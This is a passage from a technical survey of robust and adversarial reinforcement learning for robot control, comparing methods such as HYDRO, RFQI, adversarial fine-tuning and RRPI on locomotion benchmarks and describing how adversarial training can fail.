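| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah, front joint stiffness | 4,016 | 4,781 | 4,456 | 5,332 |
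| Half-Cheetah, rear motor range | 4,264 | 4,399 | 4,480 | 4,866 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 3,062 | 3,273 | 3,225 | 3,150 |
| Walker2d, foot joint stiffness | 2,056 | 2,790 | 2,652 | 2,871 |
| Hopper, gravity | 1,374 | 1,551 | 1,858 | 1,316 |
| Hopper, leg joint stiffness | 1,769 | 1,814 | 1,933 | 1,804 |

HYDRO beat RFQI in every row when both used the same log, by up to 36%, and sometimes beat it even when RFQI had ten times as much logged data. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A non-robust offline method scored 2,710 on Walker2d's foot joint and 1,823 on Hopper's leg joint, about as well as HYDRO, so those two rows provide little evidence about robustness.

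The ablations are more informative about the method. Le Pham Van and colleagues tried adding all the simulator data to the log, without selection, on the Half-Cheetah task. This did no better than using the log alone, and could do worse. Performance also fell when they selected transitions by how much the simulator differed from the nominal model rather than from the worst-case model.

In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) disturb the robot's actions during online training rather than its dynamics. They first trained policies on expert logs, then ran a million online steps in which disturbances scaled the motor commands up or down by as much as 30%, or 50% for the four-legged Ant. Before the online phase, a search algorithm found disturbances that harmed the offline policy. This avoids searching during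 online training, but the disturbances are not updated as the policy improves.

The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Robot | Test condition | Log only | Fine-tuned, no disturbance | Fine-tuned, random disturbance | Fine-tuned, adversarial disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Hopper | Normal | 111.1 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
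| Half-Cheetah | Adversarial | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | Normal | 96.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| Ant | Adversarial | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |
| Ant | Normal | 119.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the best result under adversarial disturbances for all three robots. The logs helped too, since training from scratch against the adversary reached only 57.0, 27.6 and 24.0. On Half-Cheetah, random disturbances worked almost as well. Hopper's score under normal conditions fell 27 points after adversarial fine-tuning, but it also fell 23 points after fine-tuning without any disturbance, so the adversary was probably not the main cause.

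Disturbed actions cover only some changes in the environment, because the next state is always one that another action could have produced under the nominal model. In the workshop, confusing "run" with "service" would never make a running machine more likely to break.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* describes RRPI, a method that needs no new interaction because its adversary chooses among models fitted to the log. RRPI averaged 89.1 on 18 standard datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest baseline. Replacing the worst model with a randomly chosen one lowered the scores by 1.2% to 71.9%. The benchmark tests policies in the environment that produced the log, so these figures do not measure robustness to changed physics.

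### How adversarial training goes wrong

Kim and Sreenath found RARL unstable, and they describe oscillation as a common problem with trained adversaries. Oscillation can arise even in the workshop example. Suppose the owner runs the machine every day. The adversary learns to raise the breakdown risk to 0.3, so the owner switches to servicing on day 1. The adversary then gets no feedback, and the risk it sets can drift. If the risk falls below about 0.14, running the machine looks better again and the cycle restarts.

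In a training curve, cycling appears as returns that rise and fall without settling. A more direct check is to save earlier adversaries and test the newest policy against them. Training against a mixture of the saved adversaries can also reduce the cycling. The robust Bellman equation avoids this particular problem because it computes a worst case for every action, including those the policy does not take.

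A poor value estimate can make the adversary shift probability away from the states it should sample more often. Suppose the learner in the three-outcome example has never visited the worthless state and estimates its value at 12. Resampling with λ = 5 then lowers that state's probability from 0.1 to 0.056, so the learner gets even less of the data it needs to correct the estimate. Gai and Shi guard against this by giving the adversary pessimistic value estimates, which are low for unfamiliar states and so make it sample them more often. If the policy earns about as much in the adversarial episodes as in nominal ones, the value estimates may be misdirecting the adversary, or the policy may already be robust. To find out which, the learner should try some strong perturbations that do not depend on its value estimates.

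The value estimate can also become outdated. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the adversary's strength with a learned value network. They warn that if this network lags behind the policy, the attacks can shrink to nothing or stay at full strength, and the policy may forget what it had learned. Plotting the adversary's strength during training shows either extreme.

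Some adversaries find dynamics that could never occur. For example, a heavier leg and a lower moment of inertia may each be plausible, but not together. In the walking tasks, Wang and colleagues added noise to the actions because noise on the state could produce a physically invalid position. If the adversary chooses among learned models, it may pick the one with the largest error. The designer should check the worst episodes for bodies that pass through the floor or gain energy without a source. If the adversary always chooses the extreme value of every parameter, the designer may also need to limit which combinations of values are allowed.

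A finite set of simulators can miss the worst case, which may lie between two of them, as Kim and Sreenath point out. Testing the policy at parameter values between those used in training can reveal a dip in returns.

An adversary that is too strong produces overcautious policies. In a gridworld example by Schott and colleagues, ordinary robust planning with a large uncertainty set avoids the path to the goal altogether. Wang and colleagues found that setting κ too small can make EWoK's policies too conservative. If every action fails under attack, the learner also cannot tell good actions from bad ones. The signs of this are nearly equal Q-values for all actions, a flat training curve and a sharp fall in nominal performance.

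Schott and colleagues' proposed remedy is to weaken the adversary wherever necessary to preserve a fraction α of the gap between the nominal and worst-case values. Roughly, the best action then changes only if its worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times its nominal loss. Servicing the worn machine gains 0.41 in the worst case and loses 0.11 under the nominal model, so the owner would still service it for any α below about 0.79.

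With α = 0.3, the gridworld agent reached the goal. The neural-network experiments used attacks only on observations. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength, while those trained with α = 0.6 did well over a wide range of strengths. This has not been tested for attacks on the dynamics.

### Physical systems

An engineer can load a robot with extra weight or put it on a wet floor, but such changes usually last a whole episode. A rectangular adversary might make the floor slippery only when the robot is about to turn. It would also change its choice as the policy improved, and the resulting episodes would be the ones most likely to damage the robot.

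Resampling is no easier, because a robot that has landed safely cannot return to mid-air and repeat the step. It would have to repeat the whole episode until it accepted the outcome of every step in the same attempt. At the acceptance rate from the three-outcome example, this would take about 960 attempts for a five-step episode and 920,000 for a ten-step one.

The usual substitute is to fit a simulator to real records and run the adversary there, though the adversary may exploit the simulator's errors. HYDRO's selection of transitions is another option if only an imperfect simulator is available. On the robot itself, engineers can disturb the motor commands within safe limits to imitate a weak or faulty motor. They can also start some episodes with the robot in an unusual position, such as lying on the floor, though this does not change the transition model.
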